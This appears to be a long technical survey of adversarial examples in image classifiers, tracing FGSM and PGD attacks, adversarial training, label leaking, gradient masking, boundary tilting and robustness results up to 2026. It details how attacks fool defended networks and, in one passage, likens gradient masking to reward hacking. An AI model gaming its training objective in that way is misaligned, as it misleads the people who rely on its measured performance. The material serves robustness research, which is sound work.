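| Margin | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Rise | L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (badly wrong) | 5.007 | 5.405 | 0.398 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 (barely right) | 0.644 | 0.854 | 0.210 | 0.4 |
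| 5 (safely right) | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.4 |

Once the model classifies an image with a wide margin, the attack has almost no effect, and adversarial training's penalty on the weights fades. L1 weight decay continues to penalize them at full strength. If a model is too simple to reach wide margins, the penalty from adversarial training does not fade, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that the training then only makes the model fit the data worse.

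L1 weight decay overestimates the damage from adversarial perturbations even more when there are more than two classes. It penalises the weights of each class as if an attacker could choose the worst perturbation for every class separately, although a single perturbation can rarely align with the weights of all classes. The maxout experiments on MNIST fit this account. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but with an L1 penalty on the first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with an error of more than 5% on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

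### What the maxout network gained

Goodfellow and colleagues first tried adversarial training, combined with dropout, on a maxout network with 240 units per layer. It lowered the network's error on clean MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer errors in a test set of 10,000, and some of the difference could be luck.

A larger network showed a clearer gain. With 1,600 units per layer and no adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. During adversarial training, the error on held-out clean digits, which is normally used to decide when to stop, had leveled off, so the researchers used the error on adversarial versions of those digits instead. They then retrained on all 60,000 images with five different random seeds. Four of the networks had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result on the version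 of MNIST that ignores how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. The table also includes two control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size.

| Training | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε added to each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
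| Uniform noise between −ε and +ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Noise fails both in training and as an attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. A training set could contain thousands of noisy copies of a digit without including a perturbation like the attacker's. Adversarial training selects the few points in the ε region that fool the network. The same contrast between the two methods later appeared on ImageNet, where training on noise left networks slightly easier to fool than no special training.

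The 17.9% error was measured under the same attack that had supplied the training examples, so the network's error under the best attack is at least that high. Perturbations made for the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one slightly more often, 19.6% of the time. This is odd, because an attacker who uses a network's own gradient should do better than one who has never seen the network. Examples made for the trained network fooled the ordinary one only 40.9% of the time, less than half as often as examples made for the ordinary network itself. Both results would make sense if the trained network's gradient had become a poor guide to its weaknesses. The paper interprets them as signs of greater robustness and reports no attack of more than one step on the trained network.

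### Label leaking and the failure on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small images to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on 50 machines. They replaced half the images in each batch of 32 with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for every image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because a network trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

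A network trained and tested with FGSM labelled 88.7% of adversarial images correctly at ε = 8, compared with 76.6% of clean images. The attack had failed, because it made the images easier to classify.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, so the simple pattern of pluses and minuses it adds to the image depends on that label. A network that learns to recognise the pattern for "away from panda" can classify the image as a panda without relying on the photograph. They counted a label as leaked when the network correctly classified the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassified one made without it. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took many steps, presumably because the result is then less predictable.

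They re-examined the 2014 MNIST classifier and found that it leaks labels too. It leaked the most at ε = 0.3, on 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Leaking therefore accounts for at most a small part of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this account because the effect also appeared when the attack had no access to the true labels. It reports a slightly negative correlation between the gradients on clean and altered images over a range of small perturbations. A step along the clean image's gradient can then lower the loss instead of raising it, which would raise accuracy even if the perturbation carried no information about the label. The two mechanisms are compatible, and the second is closely related to what Tramèr's group was finding at the same time.

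To avoid the leak, Kurakin and colleagues switched to a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They tested the trained network with this attack and with two attacks that take about 20 small steps at ε = 16. The table shows accuracy, with the multi-step rows taken from a slightly earlier point in training than the others.

| Attack at ε = 16 | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
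|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network was almost as accurate against one-step attacks as on clean images, but adversarial training had given it almost no protection against many-step attacks. If the loss had been close to linear within ε, the extra steps would have added little, and the two kinds of attack would have given similar results.

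Training on multi-step examples did not help either, and the researchers suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that multi-step examples transferred less often between networks. Among FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3, 56% also fooled a second copy, compared with only 13% of those from the many-step attack aimed at the least likely class. An attacker without access to the network would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network seemed able to resist.

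According to the linear explanation, less linear units should help networks resist adversarial examples. In a smaller experiment, Kurakin and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with several units that flatten out or decline for large inputs. Networks with the most strongly curved units lost 2 to 3 points of accuracy on clean images and 10 to 20 points against one-step attacks. All the replacements did better than ReLUs against some of the multi-step attacks, so the prediction was partly right.

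### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how a network can resist single-step attacks but fail against attacks that take several steps. Single-step training minimises the loss on the examples that FGSM finds, and a network can meet that objective equally well in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within ε does much harm, or it can change so that FGSM finds harmless perturbations while harmful ones remain close by. Tramèr and colleagues liken the second outcome to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way that its designers did not intend.

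The second outcome is a case of gradient masking. Goodfellow said in his 2018 lecture that such a defence leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does not make the decision boundary secure. For example, the loss might dip slightly on one side of an image before climbing steeply. The gradient at the image then points the other way, so an attacker who follows it moves away from the nearest error.

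Tramèr and colleagues tested for masking in the ImageNet network that Kurakin's group had trained. One of their attacks first moves every pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, then computes the gradient and takes a step with the remaining ε/2. This needs no more gradient computations than FGSM but starts outside the immediate neighbourhood of the image. The table shows error rates for attacks towards the least likely class, with ε = 16/256.

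| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

An ordinary network's own gradient was much more useful for attacking it than another network's gradient, but the adversarially trained network's own gradient was less useful than another's. Starting with a random step also did more damage to the trained network than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the image was worse than no information. Kurakin's group had therefore been wrong to take reassurance from transfer, because single-step examples from undefended networks worked better than expected.

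A single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained network. The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's loss was still steep around the images, with a longer gradient than the ordinary network's, but following that gradient did little to help an attacker.

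These measurements complicate the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that less linear networks would resist attack. Single-step training made a network less linear near its images, but the curvature defeated only the linear attack, and the network remained nearly as vulnerable to other attacks as before. Curvature therefore protects a network only if it keeps the loss low throughout the ε region around each image.

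The odd 19.6% from 2014 now has a likely explanation, and Tramèr and colleagues cite that result as an early hint. It is harder to judge how much the 17.9% overstated the gain, because the effect varied a lot between their MNIST networks. One convolutional network's error rose from 4.3% under FGSM to 40.6% when a random step was added before it. The fully connected network, which was closest in design to the 2014 maxout network, stayed more nearly linear, and its error rose from 25.5% to 47.5%.

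Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way labelled more than 90% of examples from that attack correctly, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step attack. The group's remedy was to make some of the training examples using other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so that the network in training could not weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. With this method, a larger Inception network's worst error under transferred attacks was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training. The network won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences against attackers who had no access to the defended network. Multi-step attacks by anyone who had its weights could still fool it.

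### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the guarantee they wanted and worked back to the training method. They wrote the goal as

minimise over θ: the average over images (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of permitted perturbations, here those with an L∞ norm of at most ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst perturbation for the current weights. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little. If the inner maximum is small at an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network there, whichever attack produced it.

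The 2014 method fits into this scheme as a shortcut, because FGSM solves the inner problem for a linear approximation of the loss. Mądry and colleagues solved it more thoroughly with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats

x ← Π(x + a·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)))

where a is a small step size and Π moves any pixel that has left the ε region back to its edge. They started each run from a random point in the region.

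For a linear classifier, PGD's repeated steps would do no better than FGSM's single step. With the three-pixel weights, ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.04 starting from the image itself, each pixel has changed by 0.08 after two steps. The third step would bring the change to 0.12, but the projection cuts it back to 0.1, which gives exactly the FGSM perturbation. Extra steps help only when the signs of the gradient change along the way. The gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD therefore roughly indicates how far its loss is from linear within ε.

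A deep network's loss has many separate peaks within the ε region, so PGD might have got stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it 100,000 times around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, but their heights were almost the same. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture rested on experimental evidence, and they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. They also found successful perturbations that had a negative dot product with the gradient at the original image, which could not happen if the loss were linear.

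The outer problem also needs a gradient. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that the trainer can lower the maximum loss by finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and lowering the loss there. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a ReLU network isn't smooth, and PGD isn't guaranteed to find the exact maximum, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

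The networks trained only on adversarial examples, with 40 steps per example on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their accuracy.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples made for a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

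The transferred examples fooled the network less often than those made with its own gradient, as expected if the gradient is informative. The 2014 and 2016 networks had been fooled more often by transferred examples. Accuracy still fell as the attacks grew stronger, so even these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

Mądry's group also trained networks with FGSM at these values of ε for comparison. The networks did badly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. Later researchers traced this failure to the networks becoming less locally linear during training. With a smaller ε, the loss function was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. The 2014 experiments used an ε of 0.25, close to the 0.3 at which FGSM training failed here, which is another reason to doubt the 17.9% figure.

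The MNIST result has its own weakness. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to black or white therefore removes most perturbations of up to 0.3. With this rounding step, a network without adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under a multi-step attack, about the same as Mądry's network. When the researchers rotated the digits by 20 degrees before the attack, the accuracy of both defences fell to 65%. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved in terms of adversarial robustness". The CIFAR-10 figures are more informative, because no comparable trick was available for photographs.

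PGD training again required a lot of computation, because each attack step needs a full backward pass through the network. Training with 7 steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, which took 53 machines, three of them backups.

### From a free gain to a price

In 2014, adversarial training had made networks better at classifying ordinary images. The later experiments mostly found the opposite:

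| Attack used in training | Data | Clean accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Goodfellow and colleagues) | MNIST | 98.86% | 99.22% |
| One step to the least likely class (Kurakin and colleagues) | ImageNet | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% |

One explanation, from Kurakin and colleagues, is that adversarial training acts as a regulariser. The large maxout network had overfitted its 60,000 training digits, so regularisation could help it. Networks trained on ImageNet still make many errors on their own training images, and regularisation makes it harder for them to fit the data.

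Mądry and colleagues stress the difficulty of the task. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points but cut through the boxes of side 2ε around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to be far more complicated. When trained with PGD, their smallest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. Larger networks did better on both clean and adversarial images, as Kurakin's group had also found. This explanation accounts better for the large loss on CIFAR-10, where the training attack was strong and the images hard. The MNIST rows alone would not settle the question, because the maxout network ignored the arrangement of the pixels and Mądry's convolutional network used it.

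Whether the defense is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary images depends on how often attacks occur. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow compared an undefended ImageNet network with one trained by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of PGD training. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network is better only when at least 7.1% of the images it receives are adversarial. He cautioned that measured accuracy under attack is usually an upper limit on the true accuracy, so the true threshold is uncertain.

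### Robust accuracy by 2026

Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every network with AutoAttack, the same set of strong attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that one of the leading networks has a robust accuracy of 71.07% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the size Mądry's group used. That group's 2017 network reached 45.8% against a less varied set of attacks, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

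Adversarially trained networks also lose much less accuracy on unaltered images than they once did. The same leading network labels 93.27% of these images correctly. Its training included 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the original training set contained. An ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues used for comparison labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

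More data and larger networks have helped a great deal, but an attacker can still fool the leading network on more than a quarter of small images drawn from ten classes. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 networks of varying robustness, including one from a 2024 scaling-law study by Bartoldson and colleagues. They judge that networks remain far less robust than human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

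CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, is also vulnerable to adversarial examples, despite having learned from a huge collection of images and captions. It can sort images into classes described in words. CLIP is old by the standards of 2026, and results for it do not show how vulnerable the newest vision-language models are.

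## Objections to the linear explanation and tests of it, 2015 to 2020

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin, at University College London, disputed the claim that a linear response to very many pixels is enough to produce adversarial examples. Other groups measured how linearly networks respond, and some tried to make networks safer by making them either less or more linear.

### Does a larger image make a classifier easier to fool?

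In the 2014 argument, the attack's effect on the score, w·δ, grows with the number of pixels n. Tanay and Griffin object that the clean image's score, w·x, grows too. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the two grow in proportion, so the larger image gives the attack no advantage.

They tested this on the MNIST 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation. They added a little random noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. Both SVMs had an error of 2.7%, and their weights formed similar patterns. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to get 99% of the test digits misclassified rose from 4.6 to 31. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these norms are 0.16 and 0.155, so the attacker still had to change each pixel by about as much in images with more than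 50 times as many pixels.

Whether the objection holds depends on how the pixels line up with the weights. Suppose each of the n weights is +1/√n or −1/√n, so that the weight vector has length 1, and every pixel lies 0.5 above or below mid-grey. An attack with ε = 0.01 then shifts the score by 0.01√n. If the pixels match the signs of the weights only by chance, the clean score is a sum of n terms of size 0.5/√n that mostly cancel, so its typical size is 0.5 for any n. If a small image with a score of 0.5 is enlarged instead, every copy of a pixel contributes with the same sign as the original, so the clean score also grows in proportion to √n.

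| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift caused by the attack | 0.28 | 2.0 |
| Clean score, chance agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean score, enlarged image | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Shift as a share of the score, chance agreement | 56% | 400% |
| Shift as a share of the score, enlarged image | 56% | 56% |

A classifier that relied on chance agreement alone would be useless, so real classifiers lie between these cases. Extra pixels help the attacker to the extent that they add weight without adding evidence about the class. Tanay and Griffin's experiment therefore shows that a large n is not enough to make a classifier fragile, but not that n is irrelevant.

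Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), however, found in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks became easier to fool as images got larger. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a convolutional network with the same number of weights for each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on the size, but the L1 norm of the input gradient, which sets the first-order effect of an L∞ attack, grew in proportion to √n.

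Their theory starts with a network's random weights before training. Designers scale these to keep signals at the same typical size from layer to layer, so a unit with n inputs gets weights of average size proportional to 1/√n. With weights of that size, as in the example above, the attack's effect grows with √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n rule for untrained ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional, almost regardless of their layout. The theorems do not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. For trained networks, the evidence is experimental.

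Enlarging the images made the networks more fragile but left the SVM as it was, which is odd because the larger images contain no new information in either case. The difference probably comes from how each model's weights are set. Suppose that every pixel becomes k² identical copies. Training an SVM favors the shortest weight vector that gives the same scores, so it divides each old weight evenly among the copies. The L1 norm of the weights also stays the same, and an L∞ attack is exactly as strong as before. The L2 distance to the boundary grows by a factor of k. For the digits, this predicts a distance of 4.6 × 200/28 ≈ 33, close to the 31 that Tanay and Griffin measured.

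A network starts from random weights instead, and these differ between copies of the same pixel. For a single linear unit, the training gradient is a multiple of the image, so training changes the weights of all the copies by the same amount and never removes the random differences between them. The differences have no effect on clean images, where the copies are equal, but an attacker can exploit them by changing each copy separately.

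This derivation covers one linear unit, and a convolutional network is more complicated, but two of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' observations fit it. Stronger PGD training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, as if the network first shrank the images back to 32 × 32. The gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, which they took as a sign that networks return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data.

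### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Moving a black-sided image along the gradient turns its right half grey by the time it reaches the boundary and white after that, so a person would change the label too.

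The dot-product formula gives the same result. The clean score lies 0.5‖w‖₁ from the boundary and the attack shifts it by ε‖w‖₁, so the attacker needs ε = 0.5 regardless of the number of pixels. This is a counterexample to the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. It does not contradict the weaker claim in *Explaining and Harnessing* that a linear model *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions. Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but they object that the linear explanation does not predict which classes of images will have adversarial examples.

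Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the linear model's perturbation looks unlike the deep network's. On MNIST, the linear model's perturbation is plainly visible and varies smoothly across the image. Tanay and Griffin show that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, although Goodfellow and colleagues had thought that a person would not connect it with 3s and 7s. GoogLeNet's perturbation of the panda looks like static and is invisible in the photograph. Tanay and Griffin conclude that fooling a linear model on MNIST does little to explain how a deep network goes wrong on photographs.

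Tanay and Griffin propose "boundary tilting" instead of the linear explanation. Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible images. A decision boundary has to separate the classes within this region, but it also extends beyond it, where the training images barely constrain its angle. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost flat along the manifold, every image is close to it.

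Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Let the first pixel be −1 in one class and +1 in the other, and let the second be noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in both. A boundary that uses only the first pixel has weights (1, 0). Tilting it by an angle θ gives weights (cos θ, sin θ), and the distance from a typical image to the boundary becomes cos θ:

| Tilt | Weights | Distance to the boundary |
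|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 |
| 81° | (0.16, 0.99) | 0.16 |
| 89° | (0.017, 1.0) | 0.017 |

Even at 89°, the noise in the second pixel would have to be 17 standard deviations from its mean to change a label, so accuracy on ordinary images is still essentially perfect. Yet a perturbation of length 0.017, almost all of it in the second pixel, is enough to cause an error. This perturbation moves the image off the manifold where the training images lie. When there are many pixels, random noise rarely points in that direction, so the tilted classifier still tolerates noise.

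Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closest. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, and they treat this classifier as the least fragile choice. A classifier's deviation angle is the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. They prove that tilting a boundary along a direction in which the data vary little can bring this angle as close to 90° as one likes while changing hardly any labels. In one example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of 0.2% of the images.

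Some tilt lowers the error rate, but beyond a certain angle, more tilt only fits chance features of the training set. To produce this overfitting, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise. An SVM with proper regularisation tilted by about 3° and did not fit the corrupted images. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the corrupted ones, and tilted by 87°. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, as GoogLeNet's do. Because the SVM is a linear classifier, this result weakens their argument from the appearance of perturbations.

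The 3s and 7s behaved the same way. As regularisation weakened across seven levels, the deviation angle rose from 4° to 83°. The test error was lowest in the middle of the range and rose towards the weak end, where the perturbations became smaller and noisier.

The type of preprocessing also mattered. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, the test error fell to 1.2%. But the SVM relied on a few pixels at the edge of the image that rarely vary, so an attacker could change the predicted label without touching the digit. Whitening, a more thorough rescaling, gave an error of 1.5% and a classifier that failed under perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁸.

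Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are tilted in a similar, nonlinear way because they overfit. If so, the right kind of regularisation should correct the tilt. They add that ordinary weight decay worked only when the classifier operated directly on pixels, and that nobody knew how to regularise a deep network properly, or whether it was possible. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any regulariser that fails may have been the wrong one.

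Some support came from Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*. They trained a generative network on each of three datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), used it to map images to nearby points on an approximate manifold, and measured how far each image moved. Adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those for ordinary networks, and training with a larger ε brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. They observed this in a small ReLU network that separated two clusters of points in the plane, but they did not plot the boundary for the image classifiers, so the evidence there is indirect.

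Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting account contradicts less of the 2014 argument than they claim. A tilted linear classifier still fails because many small changes add up along its weights, and the attack still changes its score by exactly ε‖w‖₁. Tanay and Griffin add that ‖w‖₁ can be large compared with the scores of real images because the classifier puts much of its weight on directions in which real images hardly vary.

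### Where a linear response predicts the errors

The simplest form of the linear hypothesis fails on photographs. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG on ImageNet. If f is linear with no constant term, then f(x + δ) − f(x) = f(δ) for an image x and a perturbation δ, so adding the perturbation to the image should change the score by the amount the perturbation scores alone. They removed the softmax, varied the size of δ, and found the two sides of the equation unrelated. A constant term in f would not explain this, because it would only shift one side by a fixed amount.

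The networks looked more linear close to the image. For each photograph, the researchers took the smallest perturbation they could find that caused a misclassification, drew a straight line between the score of the clean image and the score at twice that perturbation, and compared the line's midpoint with the true score there. The line's errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those from using f(δ). This check is limited, because a curve that bends one way and then back can also pass through the midpoint.

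The location of the perturbation also mattered. When Luo's group perturbed only the box around the object, AlexNet's accuracy fell almost as far as with the full perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher when they perturbed only the background. A single linear classifier for all images would be sensitive to the same pixels wherever the object was. Luo and colleagues point to the ReLUs as a possible reason for the difference. Small changes pass linearly through the many units that an object activates, but where units are off, changes have no effect until they are large enough to switch the units on.

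Other perturbations demand more of a network than the dot-product argument provides for. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, ignored the label and attacked a hidden layer instead. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), writes the task as

minimise ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x_t)‖₂², subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε

where f_l is the output of layer l and x_t is an image of another class. Sabour and colleagues found that imperceptible changes can make one photograph's internal representation mimic that of another. When they turned the altered representations back into images, the results resembled x_t.

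The 2014 argument explains how one score can move a long way, but this attack has to bring thousands of numbers to chosen values at once. Suppose a layer has m units that respond linearly, and their input gradients are equal in length and mutually perpendicular. Changing every output by a given amount then takes a perturbation √m times as long as changing just one by that amount. For 4,096 units, the width of AlexNet's last hidden layers, it is 64 times as long. A linear response could still permit the attack if the layer's outputs change fast enough with the input, but the ease of moving a single score does not show that they do.

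For small perturbations, the linear prediction is accurate. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, calculated from the gradients alone how large a perturbation each image should need:

smallest ε ≈ (lead of the top score over a rival) / (rate at which the attack closes that lead)

with the rival chosen to give the lowest value. They compared the prediction with the true smallest ε for every MNIST test image. The two agreed closely for images that were easy to fool and drifted apart for the others. This is the comparison of predicted and actual effects that the 2014 paper had not made for a network.

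Cubuk's group at Google Brain also found that, for small ε, the drop in accuracy under attack grew as Aεᴮ, with B between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM and PGD, so doubling ε roughly doubled the drop. This held for linear models, deep networks, adversarially trained networks, and even a network trained on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels. On ImageNet, attacks with ε = 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, a fifth of one brightness step, lowered every network's accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points. Two adversarially trained networks did worse than an undefended one at this ε, although they did much better at large ε.

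Cubuk and colleagues attribute the rule to the distribution of the top label's lead over the runner-up. More than 95% of successful FGSM attacks at moderate ε changed the label to the runner-up, and many images have a small lead. The share of images with a lead below some small value is about proportional to that value, which gives B ≈ 1. They conclude that adversarial examples come from the networks' uncertainty about their own predictions, not from depth or high dimension.

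The conclusion about dimension does not follow. Any classifier, even a very robust one, would have an exponent of 1 if it responds linearly to small changes and some of its leads are close to zero. The constant A reflects how fragile the classifier is. If two networks have the same leads but one is ten times as steep, the steeper one makes ten times as many errors at the same small ε. The theory replaces the steepness with its average over the dataset and does not explain what determines it, but Simon-Gabriel's group found that steepness grows with image size.

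### Networks made less linear

Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that someone would find a way to train more nonlinear networks. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks whose units operate in the flat parts of their activation functions, an idea they took from how branches of nerve cells combine signals. These saturated networks resisted gradient attacks on MNIST very well, including attacks with many steps, even though they were not trained on adversarial examples.

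They also found that the weights had a heavy-tailed distribution, with a few large ones and many near zero, and showed that such weights can protect even a linear classifier. This agrees with the dot-product argument, in which the attacker gains much less when a few pixels have most of the total weight.

Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge replied in a comment on the paper that the attacks had failed for numerical reasons. For example, the slope of a sigmoid is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which at z = 20 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, σ(20) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. If every path through the network contains such a unit, the input gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the image unchanged, although a large enough change to the pixels would still flip the label. When Brendel and Bethge stabilised the gradient computation, their attacks succeeded. This showed that the reported robustness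 might be a numerical accident, though it did not prove that saturation can never help.

Networks can also become less linear without anyone intending it. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited FGSM training, which most researchers had abandoned as ineffective. Their attack was a single PGD step from a random starting point. In six minutes they trained a CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 45% under PGD at ε = 8/255, close to what PGD training had achieved with far more computation.

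They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which a network that has been gaining robustness for many epochs (passes through the training images) can lose it all within about one epoch. Its accuracy under PGD drops towards zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. Wong's group guarded against this by testing the network with PGD on a few training images and stopping training when its accuracy on them fell.

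Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. The result is the gradient masking that Tramèr's group had described, and nothing in FGSM training then restores the network's robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this can happen even in a convolutional network with one layer and a few filters, where a single filter can make the loss highly nonlinear around an image.

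They also found that the random start does not prevent the collapse, and that it helps mainly by shortening the perturbations. The linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If the change to a pixel starts at a uniformly random value between −ε and ε, increases by 1.25ε (the step that Wong's group used) and is capped at ε, the root mean square of the final change is 0.89ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

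Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

the average of 1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + u)), with u drawn at random from within ε

The GradAlign penalty is zero if the input gradient points the same way throughout the region, which is all that FGSM requires. The three-pixel classifier meets this condition even though its loss is curved, because its gradient always lies along its weights. With GradAlign, FGSM training also worked at larger values of ε, and its results came closer to those of multi-step training. The defence that Goodfellow and colleagues derived from linearity thus works as long as the network stays nearly linear.

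### Straight and steep

"Too linear" can mean that the loss rises in a straight line or that it rises fast. The definition of γ, the local linearity measure of Qin, Martens and colleagues, leads directly to a bound that separates the two. For any δ with L∞ norm at most ε,

rise in loss ≤ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x)

The first term measures how steep the loss is, and the second measures how far it departs from a straight line. For the three-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the terms are 0.19 and 0.02, which add up to the actual rise in the loss of 0.21. A network is safe at x if both terms are small compared with the rise needed to change the label.

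FGSM training acts on the first term. With the two losses weighted equally, as in 2014, and the attacked loss replaced by its linear approximation, the training objective becomes

J̃ ≈ J + (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ‖₁

which is ordinary training plus a penalty on steepness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training some networks with the explicit penalty and others on adversarial examples from FGSM or PGD. The methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient norm almost determined how easy it was to fool, whichever method had produced it.

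Continuing to train the networks after the training loss had levelled off also increased their gradients on test images and made them much less robust, although the test error continued to fall slightly.

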